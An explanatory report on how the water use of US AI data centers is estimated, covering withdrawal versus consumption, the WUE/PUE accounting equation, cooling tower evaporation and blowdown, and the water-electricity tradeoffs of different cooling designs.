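# Water consumption of AI data centers in the United States: how it is estimated, and how cooling design and local climate change the total

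## What counts as a data center's water use

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses servers and the equipment that stores and moves their data. Almost all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, and its chips slow down or fail if that heat builds up. Air or a liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and a second system moves it out of the building. Many data centers evaporate water for this second step because it saves electricity. According to Google, in many places a water-cooled data center uses about 10% less energy than an air-cooled one. The water usually comes from the same public supply that serves nearby homes.

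AI has made data centers' water use a public question mainly by driving their growth. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that AI demand will raise data centers' share of US electricity use from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028, and more electricity means more heat. Public attention has grown even faster. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 published estimates, counts around 8,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centers and water in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about that impact, up from 41% a year earlier. At local meetings,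 people complain more often about the buildings than about AI. *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals* (Tom's Hardware) describes a database of 10,000 public comments in which water was the leading concern and only 21% of comments mentioned AI.

### Kinds of data center

Estimates differ in which data centers they cover. Analysts usually sort data centers by who runs them. A hyperscale center belongs to a large technology company, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, which runs it for its own cloud and AI services. A colocation center belongs to a firm that rents space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own servers. An enterprise center is a smaller facility that an organization runs for its own computing. Han and colleagues attribute about 48% of US data center electricity use in 2024 to colocation centers and 36–40% to hyperscale centers.

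These labels overlap and are used inconsistently. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) point out in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a brief from the water research group Pacific Institute, that "hyperscale" sometimes refers to the size of a building and sometimes to its owner. A colocation center with one big tenant can be as large as a hyperscale center. The number of data centers is also uncertain. The US Department of Energy identified 1,479 facilities as of February 2026, while the industry directory Baxtel lists 4,982. Such lists can easily omit small enterprise centers, which may matter for water use. Masanet cites an estimate of around 13,000 midsize enterprise centers in the United States that consume about as much water on site per unit of electricity as larger data centers do.

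None of the three types is specific to AI, because one hyperscale or colocation building can run AI models alongside e-mail and video. Most national water totals cover all data centers, so estimating the water use of AI servers alone requires a further assumption about their share of the electricity.

### Withdrawal, consumption and discharge

Withdrawal is the water a data center takes from a river, lake, aquifer or public supply. Discharge is the part it returns, most often as wastewater to a municipal treatment plant. Consumption is the difference between the two, most of it water that has evaporated.

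The first phase of a planned data center in Virginia has an allocation of 2 million gallons per day (MGD) of water and 0.57 MGD of wastewater capacity, as Han and colleagues report. If the site used both in full, its withdrawal would be 2 MGD, its discharge 0.57 MGD and its consumption 1.43 MGD, and a newspaper could print either the first or the last of these as its "water use". (These are ceilings that the utility has agreed to serve; flows on an ordinary day should be well below them.)

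Google's parent company, Alphabet, withdrew 14,689 million gallons of water in 2025, discharged 3,820 million and consumed 10,869 million, or 74% of what it withdrew, according to the schedule in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. These figures cover the whole company worldwide, including offices, but exclude seawater. Cooley and Shimabuku found the same 74% as the median for 36 large data centers that reported both withdrawal and consumption. Individual sites ranged from 10% to 94%, so the median is reasonable for converting between total withdrawal and consumption across many sites, but poor for a single site.

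Most other users of public water consume a much smaller share of what they take in, about 12% on average across US public supplies. This makes the popular comparison with households easy to get wrong. The median facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's larger set of 65 withdraws about 121,000 gallons a day and consumes about 88,000. An average US home takes in 138 gallons a day for indoor use, so the facility withdraws as much as roughly 880 homes. If homes consume 12% of what they take in (a rough guess, since the average for public supplies also includes lawns and businesses), the facility consumes as much as about 5,300 homes. Dividing its consumption by the full 138 gallons gives only about 640 homes, because that ignores the water homes send back down the drain. Masanet found that 18 of the 31 studies compared data centers with everyday water uses, and that only 7 of those compared like with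 like and gave a source.

Sources also define these terms differently. Masanet reserves "withdrawal" for water leaving the river or aquifer and uses "input" for water arriving at the data center, because leaky mains can make the first larger than the second. Han and colleagues use "withdrawal" for municipal water delivered to the site as well. Cooley and Shimabuku count water as consumed if it does not return to its original source, whereas Masanet treats wastewater as discharge wherever it ends up. A data center that draws on one river and whose wastewater ends up in another would therefore have a much higher consumption under Cooley and Shimabuku's definition.

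### Direct, indirect and embodied water

Direct water is the water used at the data center itself. At sites that cool by evaporating water, cooling uses most of it. Smaller amounts go to humidifying the air, which prevents static discharge, and to kitchens and restrooms. Sites with sealed cooling loops also need water to fill the pipes, which none of the 31 studies in Masanet's review counted. The omission seems minor, since Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 megawatts (MW) of peak IT capacity takes 0.47 to 1.5 million liters to fill, about what three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

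Indirect water is the water used to generate the electricity that a data center draws. It is usually larger than direct consumption, and was 2.4 to 12 times as large in the studies that Cooley and Shimabuku collected. Han and colleagues exclude it when they study the strain on public water systems because most of it is not drinking water. Direct water is therefore the relevant measure for a town's water system, but assessing the effect on the country's rivers and aquifers requires both.

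Embodied water is the water used to make the chips, other equipment and building materials. Most totals leave it out. Only five of the 31 studies estimated any of it, and one of those covered only the water used to generate electricity for desalination. In their reports, companies sometimes borrow terms from carbon accounting and call direct water Scope 1, indirect water from electricity Scope 2, and supply-chain water Scope 3.

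In most of the literature, a data center's total water use means direct plus indirect use and excludes Scope 3, the water used in the supply chain. Scope 3 is left out because supplier data are missing, and nobody has shown that the quantity is small. Han and colleagues cite a study in which Scope 3 made up more than 99% of one large technology company's water footprint. That share covers the company's whole supply chain, so it can't be applied directly to data centers, but it suggests that reported totals may omit a lot of water.

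### From electricity to liters

Many large operators do not publish water figures for individual sites, so analysts usually estimate water use from IT electricity, using three ratios. IT electricity is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use, excluding cooling and power losses.

- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of direct water per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of IT electricity. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
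- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data center's total electricity divided by its IT electricity. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power losses add 20% to what the IT equipment uses.
- The energy water intensity factor (EWIF) is the number of liters of water per kWh of electricity supplied by the grid or a power plant.

Put together, they give the accounting equation:

**total water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × EWIF**

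The first term is direct water use and the second is indirect. PUE appears only in the second term because power plants supply electricity to the cooling equipment as well as the servers, whereas WUE is already measured per unit of IT electricity.

A data center with a constant IT load of 100 MW, a WUE of 0.5, a PUE of 1.2 and an EWIF of 2 would use roughly 2.5 billion liters of water a year, 83% of it indirect. Over the year's 8,760 hours, the IT equipment uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 876 million kWh. Direct water use is 876 million × 0.5 = 438 million liters, about 0.32 MGD. The whole site draws 876 × 1.2 = 1,051 GWh, and at 2 liters per kWh the power plants use about 2,102 million liters.

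The inputs are round numbers, but the WUE and PUE are typical. Han and colleagues list WUEs from 0.06 to 1.36 and PUEs from 1.08 to 1.46 for five hyperscale and seven colocation companies in 2024. EWIF varies widely with the type of power plant and the accounting method.

IT electricity multiplies both terms, so a percentage error in it produces the same percentage error in the total. If the 100 MW in the example were the draw of the whole site, the IT load would be only 83 MW, and both direct and indirect water use would fall by a sixth. Reducing direct water use can also increase indirect use. At an EWIF of 2, a cooling system that used no water but raised PUE by 0.25 would leave the total unchanged, because generating the extra electricity would use 0.5 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, the same amount saved on site.

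Masanet writes the equation as a sum over types of data center and periods of time, with every factor tied to the same region and the same kind of water use. Adding direct consumption to indirect withdrawal gives a meaningless total, which can be huge because published withdrawal factors reach more than 200 liters per kWh for some power plants, while consumption factors for similar plants stay below 5.

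### Several ways to measure WUE

The equation treats WUE as one number, but operators can measure it in several ways. The main reference is part 9 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2022), the international standard numbered 30134-9. Its general formula takes the year's water input, subtracts the water returned, and divides the result by IT electricity, which makes WUE a measure of consumption. The standard then sets out three measurement categories that do not quite follow the formula:

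- Category 1 counts all the water taken in and subtracts nothing.
- Category 2 subtracts water that leaves the site for non-industrial reuse.
- Category 3 subtracts industrial reuse too, leaves out rainwater, and adds the water used to generate the site's energy.

All three categories count wastewater that nobody reuses. A site that sends all its discharge to the sewer for disposal therefore has the same WUE in Category 2 as in Category 1, and both are higher than a WUE based only on the water it consumes.

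Suppose that the 100 MW site consumes 75% of the water it takes in. It then withdraws 584 million liters a year and discharges 146 million. Suppose also that it collects no rainwater, and that half of the discharge goes to irrigate a park, which local rules treat as non-industrial reuse. The same building then has five different water intensities:

| Measure | Water counted (million liters) | Electricity (GWh) | Liters per kWh |
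|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption over IT electricity | 438 | 876 | 0.50 |
| Category 1 | 584 | 876 | 0.67 |
| Category 2 | 511 | 876 | 0.58 |
| Category 3 | 2,613 | 876 | 2.98 |
| Consumption over total electricity | 438 | 1,051 | 0.42 |

Category 3 is easy to spot because it includes indirect water. Using it in the first term of the equation would count power plants' water use twice. The other categories are similar enough to be confused with one another. Treating the Category 1 value as consumption overstates direct consumption by a third.

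The last row reflects a common practice in the research literature. More than a third of the studies of direct water that Masanet reviewed divided water by total electricity instead of IT electricity, often following a 2014 value from an earlier national study. This causes no error if the analyst then multiplies by total electricity, but multiplying by IT electricity would understate this site's direct water by a sixth. Readers often can't check which one the analyst used, since none of the 31 studies stated the measurement category behind its WUE.

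PUE has a similar problem. Operators can meter IT electricity at the output of the backup power system, after the power distribution units, or at the inlet of the IT equipment itself. The first two readings include some losses on the way to the servers, which inflates IT electricity and lowers the calculated PUE. Only the third reading fits the equation. If the meter at the backup system read 3% more than the servers receive, the example's calculated PUE would be about 1.17 instead of 1.2, and the estimate of indirect water would fall by about 60 million liters a year.

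## How a cooling tower uses water

WUE is an input to the accounting equation. At a data center with cooling towers, it depends mainly on how much heat the towers must remove by evaporation and how much water the operator drains to keep minerals from building up.

### From the rack to the outside air

In the conventional design Masanet describes for midsize and large data centers, heat passes through three loops of moving fluid on its way out of the building.

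1. The IT cooling loop runs through the racks, the frames that hold the servers. Cool air or liquid enters a rack, absorbs the heat and leaves warm. AI chips give off so much heat in so little space that operators increasingly pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. Even then, air still carries about 20% or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks, according to Han and colleagues.
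2. The primary loop usually carries chilled water. It takes up the heat in a heat exchanger, where the two fluids pass close together without mixing. The warmed water then flows to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator: an electric compressor moves heat from the chiller's cold side to its hot side, the condenser.
3. The outdoor loop carries water past the condenser, where it picks up the heat, and on to a cooling tower, which releases the heat into the outside air.

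In cool weather the tower can often cool the water enough by itself, so the operator turns the chiller off. Engineers call this free cooling. It saves electricity, but a tower running wet still evaporates water.

In this design nearly all the evaporation happens in the outdoor loop, so readers can learn very little about a site's water use from a company's statement that its servers use "closed-loop" cooling. Han and colleagues describe a data center under construction that recirculates the same water through its servers but has still secured 8 MGD, mostly for evaporative cooling on the hottest days. Water evaporates even when the outdoor loop is also closed, because a closed-circuit tower keeps that loop's water inside a coil and sprays other water over the outside of the coil.

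### Why evaporation removes so much heat

In an open tower, nozzles spray the warm water over a packing called fill, which spreads it into thin films or droplets with a large surface area. Fans draw outside air through the fill. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest, now cooler, collects in a basin at the bottom and flows back to the condenser.

Water needs energy to evaporate, and it takes most of that energy from the water left behind. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026), which simulates data center cooling in 57 cities, approximates the energy needed as 2,501 − 2.361*T* kilojoules per kilogram, where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius of the air leaving the tower. At 30 °C, this is about 2,430 kilojoules for each liter that evaporates. Cooling a liter of water by 10 °F (5.6 °C), a standard drop across a tower, releases only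 about 23 kilojoules. Evaporating one liter can therefore cool roughly 100 others by that much, which is why a tower loses only about 1% of its circulating water on each pass.

Evaporation can also cool water to a lower temperature than dry air can. According to ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the main US society of cooling engineers, a tower can bring water to within 4 to 5 °F of the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach in the surrounding air. Air-cooled equipment can economically get only within about 20 °F of the ordinary air temperature, which is higher than the wet-bulb temperature. Colder water from the tower reduces the work of the chiller's compressor, which accounts for most of the electricity saving.

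### Liters per kilowatt-hour

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.43 megajoules of heat. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water (3.6 / 2.43).

Most towers evaporate less than this for each kilowatt-hour of heat they shed, because some of the heat warms the air passing through. ASHRAE's rule of thumb for typical design conditions is that 1% of the circulating water evaporates for each 12.5 °F of cooling. If all the heat went into evaporation, 1% would evaporate for about every 10.4 °F of cooling, so the rule implies that evaporation carries around 84% of the heat and uses about 1.24 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Evaporation carries a smaller share of the heat when the air is cooler, so the average over a year is lower than the design rate.

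In hot, dry weather the share can exceed 100%. If the incoming air is warmer than the air leaving the tower, evaporation absorbs heat from the air as well as from the water, so the tower uses more than 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of heat from the data center.

The tower also rejects more heat than the servers produce. The electricity used by a chiller's compressor ends up as heat in the condenser. ASHRAE explains that engineers traditionally sized a tower to reject 15,000 British thermal units for every 12,000 that the chiller removes from the building, a 25% allowance for the compressor's heat. Newer chillers add much less. Indoor fans, pumps and backup power units also turn electricity into heat, most of which leaves through the same loops.

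In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, sending warmer water to the racks reduces water use because chillers run for fewer hours and add less heat. Raising the water temperature above about 33 °C brings little further benefit, because at that temperature towers alone can already do the cooling for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone modeled. Simulated WUE ranges from 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity across climates and water temperatures. These values include both drained and evaporated water and assume that the tower sprays water whenever the air is above freezing, which Zhang and colleagues call a common but conservative practice.

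The IT equipment in the earlier example, a data center with a constant IT load of 100 MW, uses 2.4 million kWh a day. If cooling towers serve the whole site, cooling equipment and power losses add 20% to the heat, and evaporation removes 84% of the total, the towers evaporate about 3.6 million liters (950,000 gallons) a day. Multiplying IT electricity by 1.5 liters per kWh gives the same answer because the two corrections roughly cancel (1.2 × 0.84 ≈ 1), but they would not cancel with an old chiller or on a cold day.

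Running at this rate all year would mean a consumption-based WUE of about 1.5. All 12 companies in Han and colleagues' data are below that, with the highest at 1.36. This is expected, because a company's average includes cool weather and sites that evaporate little or no water.

### Blowdown and cycles of concentration

Evaporation removes water and leaves dissolved minerals behind. If nobody drained the tower, calcium, magnesium, silica and chloride would build up until they formed hard scale on pipes and heat exchangers or corroded the metal. Operators therefore drain some of the concentrated water, called blowdown, and add fresh water, called makeup, to replace both the blowdown and the water that evaporated.

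Towers also lose water as drift, which is droplets carried away by the air. *WaterSense at Work* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide for commercial buildings, puts drift at 0.05 to 0.2% of the circulating flow, or less than 0.005% with modern equipment. Since evaporation is about 1% of the flow, drift could add 5 to 20% to the water lost to evaporation with old equipment, but adds less than 0.5% with modern equipment. The calculations below ignore drift and leaks.

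Cycles of concentration, *C*, is the ratio of the mineral concentration in the blowdown to that in the makeup. At four cycles, the blowdown is four times as mineral-rich as the fresh water. In steady operation, the minerals entering with the makeup must equal those leaving with the blowdown, so the volume of blowdown is makeup / *C*. Makeup also has to replace everything that leaves the tower, so makeup = evaporation + blowdown. Combining the two gives:

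**makeup = evaporation × C / (C − 1)**

**blowdown = evaporation / (C − 1)**

The share of makeup that evaporates is then 1 − 1/*C*. For the 100 MW example, with evaporation fixed at 950,000 gallons a day, the results are:

| Cycles | Makeup (gallons a day) | Blowdown (gallons a day) | Share that evaporates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,900,000 | 950,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,425,000 | 475,000 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,267,000 | 317,000 | 75% |
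| 6 | 1,140,000 | 190,000 | 83% |
| 9 | 1,069,000 | 119,000 | 89% |

At four cycles of concentration, the site takes in about 1.27 million gallons of water per day. This is within the 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons per day of peak capacity that Han and colleagues estimate for a 100 MW load with evaporative cooling outside hot climates.

Most of the possible saving comes from the first few cycles. Going from two to four saves 633,000 gallons a day, while going from six to nine saves about 71,000. EPA and the Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* both state that raising cycles from three to six cuts makeup by 20% and blowdown by 50%. The 20% matches the formula, but the 50% seems to be a mistake, because blowdown falls from 475,000 to 190,000 gallons, which is 60%.

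Operators can measure *C* by comparing the electrical conductivity of the two streams, which rises with dissolved minerals, or by dividing the metered makeup by the metered blowdown. The two results should agree. EPA says that if the metered ratio is more than 10% higher than the conductivity ratio, the tower may be losing water through a leak, an overflow or excessive drift.

### How much of the intake evaporates

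Han and colleagues report that data centers typically consume 70 to 90% of the water they take in, and the 75% expected at four cycles is near the lower end of that range. Their evidence is limited, because they assumed 75% for seven of the 12 companies. The shares for the other five are 72, 77, 78, 78 and 91%.

If all the water went through towers, a share of 72% would correspond to 3.6 cycles under the formula and 78% to 4.5, both ordinary values. The company at 91% would need about 11 cycles, which is possible but unusual. It may instead use a lot of water in humidifiers, which drain very little. Restrooms and kitchens lower the share, since most of their water goes down the drain.

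Evaporation also explains why data centers consume a larger share of their water than the 12% average for public water supplies. Han and colleagues cite 5 to 15% for urban homes, about 10% for offices and about 20% for factories. Most of these customers use water for washing or carrying away waste and then send the water to the sewer, whereas a cooling tower works by evaporating it.

A high consumed share does not by itself mean that a tower wastes water. Raising the tower in the example from three to six cycles cuts intake by 285,000 gallons a day and leaves evaporation unchanged, so the consumed share rises from 67% to 83%. Comparisons between sites therefore need the volume consumed as well as the percentage.

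### What limits the number of cycles

The chemistry of the local water is the main limit on the number of cycles. Hard water, which is high in calcium and magnesium, starts to form scale after fewer cycles. Scale insulates the surfaces that transfer heat, so the chiller needs more electricity. The metals in the system also affect the limit, because some corrode faster than others in salty water.

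Chemical treatment raises the limit. The Department of Energy describes adding acid, which turns scale-forming carbonates into more soluble compounds, and softening the water by ion exchange, which removes calcium and magnesium. An overdose of acid can severely damage the system. Operators also add scale and corrosion inhibitors, and biocides against algae and bacteria (including *Legionella*, which can spread to people through drift). The Department of Energy warns that some treatment vendors may be reluctant to improve water efficiency, because the site would then buy fewer chemicals.

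Guides differ on how many cycles of concentration are normal. EPA and the Department of Energy report that many systems run at two to four cycles and that six or more might be possible. The University of Illinois gives four to six for most chemically treated towers on unsoftened water. The Texas Water Development Board's *Cooling Towers* (2004) sets four as the minimum for drinking-quality water and considers six to eight achievable. Zhang and colleagues assume nine in their simulation, which makes blowdown an eighth of evaporation. The guides cover cooling towers in general, and large data centers may manage their water more closely than schools or office buildings do. But of the five company shares that Han and colleagues did not have to assume, four imply about four cycles, so four is a sensible default for an estimate.

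The Texas guide allows fewer cycles for reclaimed wastewater, which usually contains more minerals than drinking water. A site that switches from drinking water at six cycles to reclaimed water at three would take in 25% more water, but it would use no drinking water in its towers.

Operators can also clean and reuse blowdown. *AWT*, a page from the US General Services Administration (GSA), reports a trial in which a recovery system cut blowdown by 53% and total water use by 16%. If evaporation stayed the same, these figures imply that blowdown was about 30% of intake before the trial and that the system raised the tower's equivalent cycles from 3.3 to about 6.

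### Where the blowdown goes

At four cycles of concentration, the 100 MW site drains about 317,000 gallons a day, a quarter of its intake, and would usually send this water to a municipal treatment plant. EPA and the Department of Energy suggest that operators ask their utility for a credit on sewer charges for the water that evaporates.

A presenter told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026) that blowdown isn't typically "dirty" in the way household sewage is, but contains concentrated salts and minerals and needs treatment. Campbell (2026), in a presentation for the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, lists biocides, anti-scaling agents, corrosion inhibitors, heavy metals and the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS as possible contaminants, and warns that municipal plants do not normally target some of these pollutants. The first three are standard chemicals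 for treating cooling water, and how much harm they do depends on the dose and on what the receiving plant can remove.

Some sites send their cooling water elsewhere. According to the Washington Department of Ecology, Microsoft has applied for a state permit to discharge cooling water with additives from its data center in Malaga, Washington, to a regional port authority. In northeast Oregon, the Port of Morrow collects wastewater from food processors and data centers and sends it to farms to spread on their fields. Over the years, this put too much nitrogen on the land and contributed to nitrate pollution in the groundwater that residents drink. OPB's *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* (2026) names Amazon as one of 17 defendants in the residents' lawsuit. A cooling tower can worsen this kind of problem even if it adds no nitrogen, because at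 four cycles its blowdown has about four times the nitrate concentration of the supply water.

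## Cooling designs that use less water, and their electricity cost

A data center can cut its direct water use by running its cooling towers for fewer hours or by having none, but this usually uses more electricity. Evaporation can cool equipment below the temperature of the outside air, so on a hot day a system without evaporation has to use compressors or faster fans to provide that extra cooling.

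The extra electricity needed to save water depends on the cooling design. Lei, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads*, simulated eight designs in 19 climate zones. Chillers with cooling towers had the highest WUEs, while air-cooled chillers had low WUEs but typically higher PUEs. Some changes lowered both WUE and PUE, and the largest combined savings came from cooling with outside air and spraying water into it on warm days.

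### What evaporates in each design

In the conventional design of chiller and cooling tower, the tower evaporates water all year, usually even when the chiller is off.

An air-cooled chiller uses the same refrigeration cycle, but fans blow outside air over its condenser, so nothing evaporates outdoors. The compressor needs more electricity per unit of heat as the outside air gets hotter, and on a 40 °C afternoon it has to push heat into 40 °C air instead of cooler tower water. Karimi, Shinh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy and water dynamics in data center cooling*, modeled a year of hourly operation in Phoenix for three cooling systems. Air-cooled chillers used the most electricity, and water-cooled chillers used the most water on site. Some small data centers have direct-expansion units, which work like home air conditioners and don't evaporate water outdoors either.

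Many data centers can turn off their chillers for part of the year by blowing filtered outside air through the server rooms. The fans use much less electricity than a chiller, and water is needed only to humidify air that is too dry. Even in Phoenix, outside air could cool a data center for 35% of the year in Karimi and colleagues' model, if barriers kept the cold supply air separate from the servers' warm exhaust. Using outside air cut the energy use of the air-cooled chiller system by about 22% and the on-site water use of the water-cooled system by 29%.

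Evaporative assistance extends the hours in which outside air is cool enough to use. In the direct version, a spray or wet pad cools and humidifies the air before it reaches the servers. In the indirect version, water cools a separate stream of air, which then cools the supply air through a heat exchanger without adding humidity. Both versions can also drain some water to flush out contaminants.

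Microsoft adopted outside-air cooling with evaporative assistance as its main cooling method as early as 2008. Priest and Solomon (2026) report in *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that these sites use water only when the outside temperature exceeds 29.4 °C, which never happens in parts of northern Europe but happens for up to 40% of the year in Phoenix. They say the method uses up to 90% less water than traditional water-based cooling. Karimi and colleagues modeled a Phoenix data center and found that this method could cool it for only 64% of the year. Microsoft relies on the method there anyway, so the limit probably depends on how warm and humid an operator lets the server rooms get.

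A dry cooler uses fans to blow outside air over a coil carrying warm liquid from the building, without a compressor or evaporating water. This works only while the outside air is several degrees cooler than the liquid needs to be, so in hotter weather the site also needs a chiller or evaporative assistance. Spraying water into the air entering the coil cools that air, so the fans can slow down. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a fan running at 80% speed needs about half its full power.

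The temperature at which spraying starts largely determines how much water such a system uses. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid-cooled racks connected to closed-circuit towers, which can run wet or dry. The median WUE was 1.21 when spraying started at 1 °C, 0.82 at 10 °C, 0.37 at 20 °C and 0.03 at 30 °C. The same equipment can therefore rank among the designs that use the most water or the least, depending on its control settings.

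Liquid cooling carries heat from the racks to another loop, and water and electricity use still depend on how the operator rejects the heat from there. This is true whether the liquid runs through cold plates on the chips, through a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door, or around servers immersed in a bath. The operator can reject the heat through a wet tower, an air-cooled chiller, or a dry cooler with or without evaporative assistance. A few sites instead pass river or sea water through a heat exchanger and return all of it, so they withdraw very large amounts of water but consume almost none.

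Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, give water intensities for ten designs, adapted from *The water use of data center workloads*, the published version of Lei and colleagues' review. Their totals include water used at power plants. Subtracting that part leaves these amounts of direct water:

| Design | What evaporates, and when | Liters per kWh of total electricity |
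|---|---|---|
| Chiller with cooling tower | Tower water, all year | 1.90 |
| Same, with the chiller off in cool weather | Tower water, all year | 1.87 |
| Outside air, with a tower-cooled chiller as backup | Tower water, when outside air is too warm | 0.98 |
| Same, with evaporative assistance | Sprayed water on warm days, tower water when the chiller runs | 0.55 |
| Air-cooled chiller | Humidifier water only | 0.03 |
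| Outside air, with an air-cooled chiller as backup | Humidifier water only | 0.02 |
| Liquid-cooled racks with chiller and cooling tower | Tower water, all year | 1.75 |
| Liquid-cooled racks with an assisted dry cooler | Sprayed water on hot days | 0.14 |

These values are per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, so multiplying them by each design's PUE gives its WUE. At a PUE of 1.2, the first row's value gives a WUE of about 2.3. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid also list 0.02 for outside air with evaporative assistance and an air-cooled chiller, the same value as without the assistance. This is probably too low, because the assistance evaporates water.

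The table shows that liquid-cooled racks use almost as much water as air-cooled ones when both reject heat through cooling towers (1.75 against 1.87–1.90). Replacing the tower with an assisted dry cooler cuts water use by 92%.

### Water and electricity together

Fewer sources give both WUE and PUE for the same facilities. The next table combines company averages from Han and colleagues, Microsoft's figures for its Phoenix data centers, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations.

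| Cooling | WUE | PUE | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooling towers | 1.13 | 1.09 | Google's US data centers, 2024 (PUE is worldwide) |
| Mostly air, with evaporative assistance | 0.10–0.14 | 1.08–1.14 | Two hyperscale companies, 2024 |
| Outside air with direct assistance in Phoenix | 2.24 | 1.22 | Microsoft, 2022 |
| Liquid-cooled racks with wet towers | 0.38–2.63 | 1.07–1.18 | Simulated, 19 climate zones |
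| Liquid-cooled racks with dry coolers | 0 | 1.07–1.19 | Simulated, 19 climate zones |

Both simulated systems include chillers for the hours when the tower or dry cooler can't provide enough cooling. The ranges cover rack water temperatures from 20 to 50 °C.

The company averages show no clear tradeoff between water and electricity. One company that mostly relies on assisted air cooling used about an eighth as much water per kilowatt-hour as Google, with nearly the same PUE. The water saving may still have required more electricity. The companies build in different places, run their servers at different temperatures and lose different amounts of power in their electrical equipment, and any of these differences can hide the effect of the cooling design.

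Microsoft's Phoenix data centers are the clearest case of evaporative assistance using a lot of water. Their 2022 WUE was about twice that of Google's fleet, which relies heavily on cooling towers, even though the Phoenix sites used water for less than half of the year. This is partly because direct assistance has to cool the incoming air regardless of how much heat the servers produce. Suppose the outside air is at 40 °C, the servers need air at 25 °C, and they warm it by 12 °C. Evaporation then has to remove 15/12 as much heat as the servers produce, which takes about 1.9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of server heat.

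Even if the systems ran at that rate for half the year, the annual average would be below 1, so something else must have more than doubled the water use. Drained water and overcooling are possible causes. Priest and Solomon report that Microsoft later cut the WUE of its Phoenix data centers by 23% in one year, partly by improving temperature and humidity settings and reducing overcooling.

### What "closed loop" means

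A loop is closed if the same fluid keeps circulating through sealed pipes. As Masanet explains, the chilled-water loop inside a data center is always closed, and so is any loop that carries liquid to the racks. A company can therefore truthfully say a site has closed-loop cooling even if cooling towers outside evaporate millions of liters a day.

Meta's 1-gigawatt data center in Lebanon, Indiana, is the closed-loop site mentioned earlier that has secured 8 MGD of water. Han and colleagues quote Meta's statement that the data center will use no water for most of the year.

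A non-evaporative system still needs water for the first fill of its chilled-water loop, about 0.5 to 1.5 million liters at 100 MW of peak IT capacity. Masanet's estimate uses a rule of thumb of 3 to 10 gallons per ton of cooling capacity (a ton is 12,000 British thermal units per hour) and about 34,000 tons of capacity. Multiplying these inputs gives slightly less, 0.39 to 1.3 million liters. The difference hardly matters, because cooling towers would evaporate the published amount in roughly 3 to 10 hours at the 3.6 million liters a day calculated for the 100 MW example.

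The rack and outdoor loops also need filling if they use water, and operators occasionally flush and refill closed loops to remove contaminants. Humidifiers can use more water than this. Han and colleagues cite a planning document in which humidification alone could take millions of gallons a year at a large data center. Rooms with liquid-cooled racks often need humidification too. Restrooms and kitchens use about as much water as those in an office building with the same number of staff.

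For a site's neighbors, the useful distinction is between evaporative and non-evaporative heat rejection. Grizzel (2026), in *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers*, describes a system that is both closed and non-evaporative. Liquid absorbs heat at the processors and flows to radiator-like coils, and fans blow outdoor air across the coils. Tankers deliver the initial fill, and the system then needs neither regular makeup water nor blowdown. Grizzel gives no figure for the system's electricity use.

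### How much electricity dry cooling costs

The best evidence would come from buildings in the same place that are identical except that one uses wet cooling and the other uses dry cooling. Two pairs of real sites come close to this.

The first pair is in Phoenix, where Han and colleagues compare monthly measurements from 2019 for a data center with 54 MW of IT capacity and dry coolers, and another with 34.5 MW and cooling towers. The site with cooling towers used water for cooling but needed less electricity for each unit of IT electricity. Both sites had the same climate, which removes the main problem with comparing company averages. However, the buildings differed in size and may have differed in other ways, and the measurements predate today's liquid-cooled AI racks.

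Of two Google data centers in Nevada, the one with mostly non-evaporative cooling had an annual average PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the one that relied heavily on evaporation, according to Han and colleagues, who cite Google's environmental report. The evaporative site therefore used about 6 to 9% less electricity per unit of computing equipment load. This is consistent with Google's general claim of about 10%, but both figures come from Google.

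In the 100 MW example, the site draws 120 MW with towers and a PUE of 1.2. A PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher would add about 8 to 12 MW, or 67 to 107 GWh a year. If the towers had a WUE of 1.13, like Google's US average, removing them would save about 990 million liters of water a year on site. Each liter saved would therefore take roughly 0.07 to 0.11 kWh, and generating that electricity may also use water.

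The difference in electricity use is larger on hot days than the annual average, and grids are often short of power on those days too. Amazon has claimed that evaporative cooling at its planned Louisiana campuses "reduces electricity demand by 25–35%" compared with waterless cooling during summer peaks. If this means the whole site's demand, a site with a PUE of 1.2 at that hour using evaporative cooling would have a PUE of 1.6 to 1.85 with waterless cooling, far above the annual averages of modern hyperscale companies.

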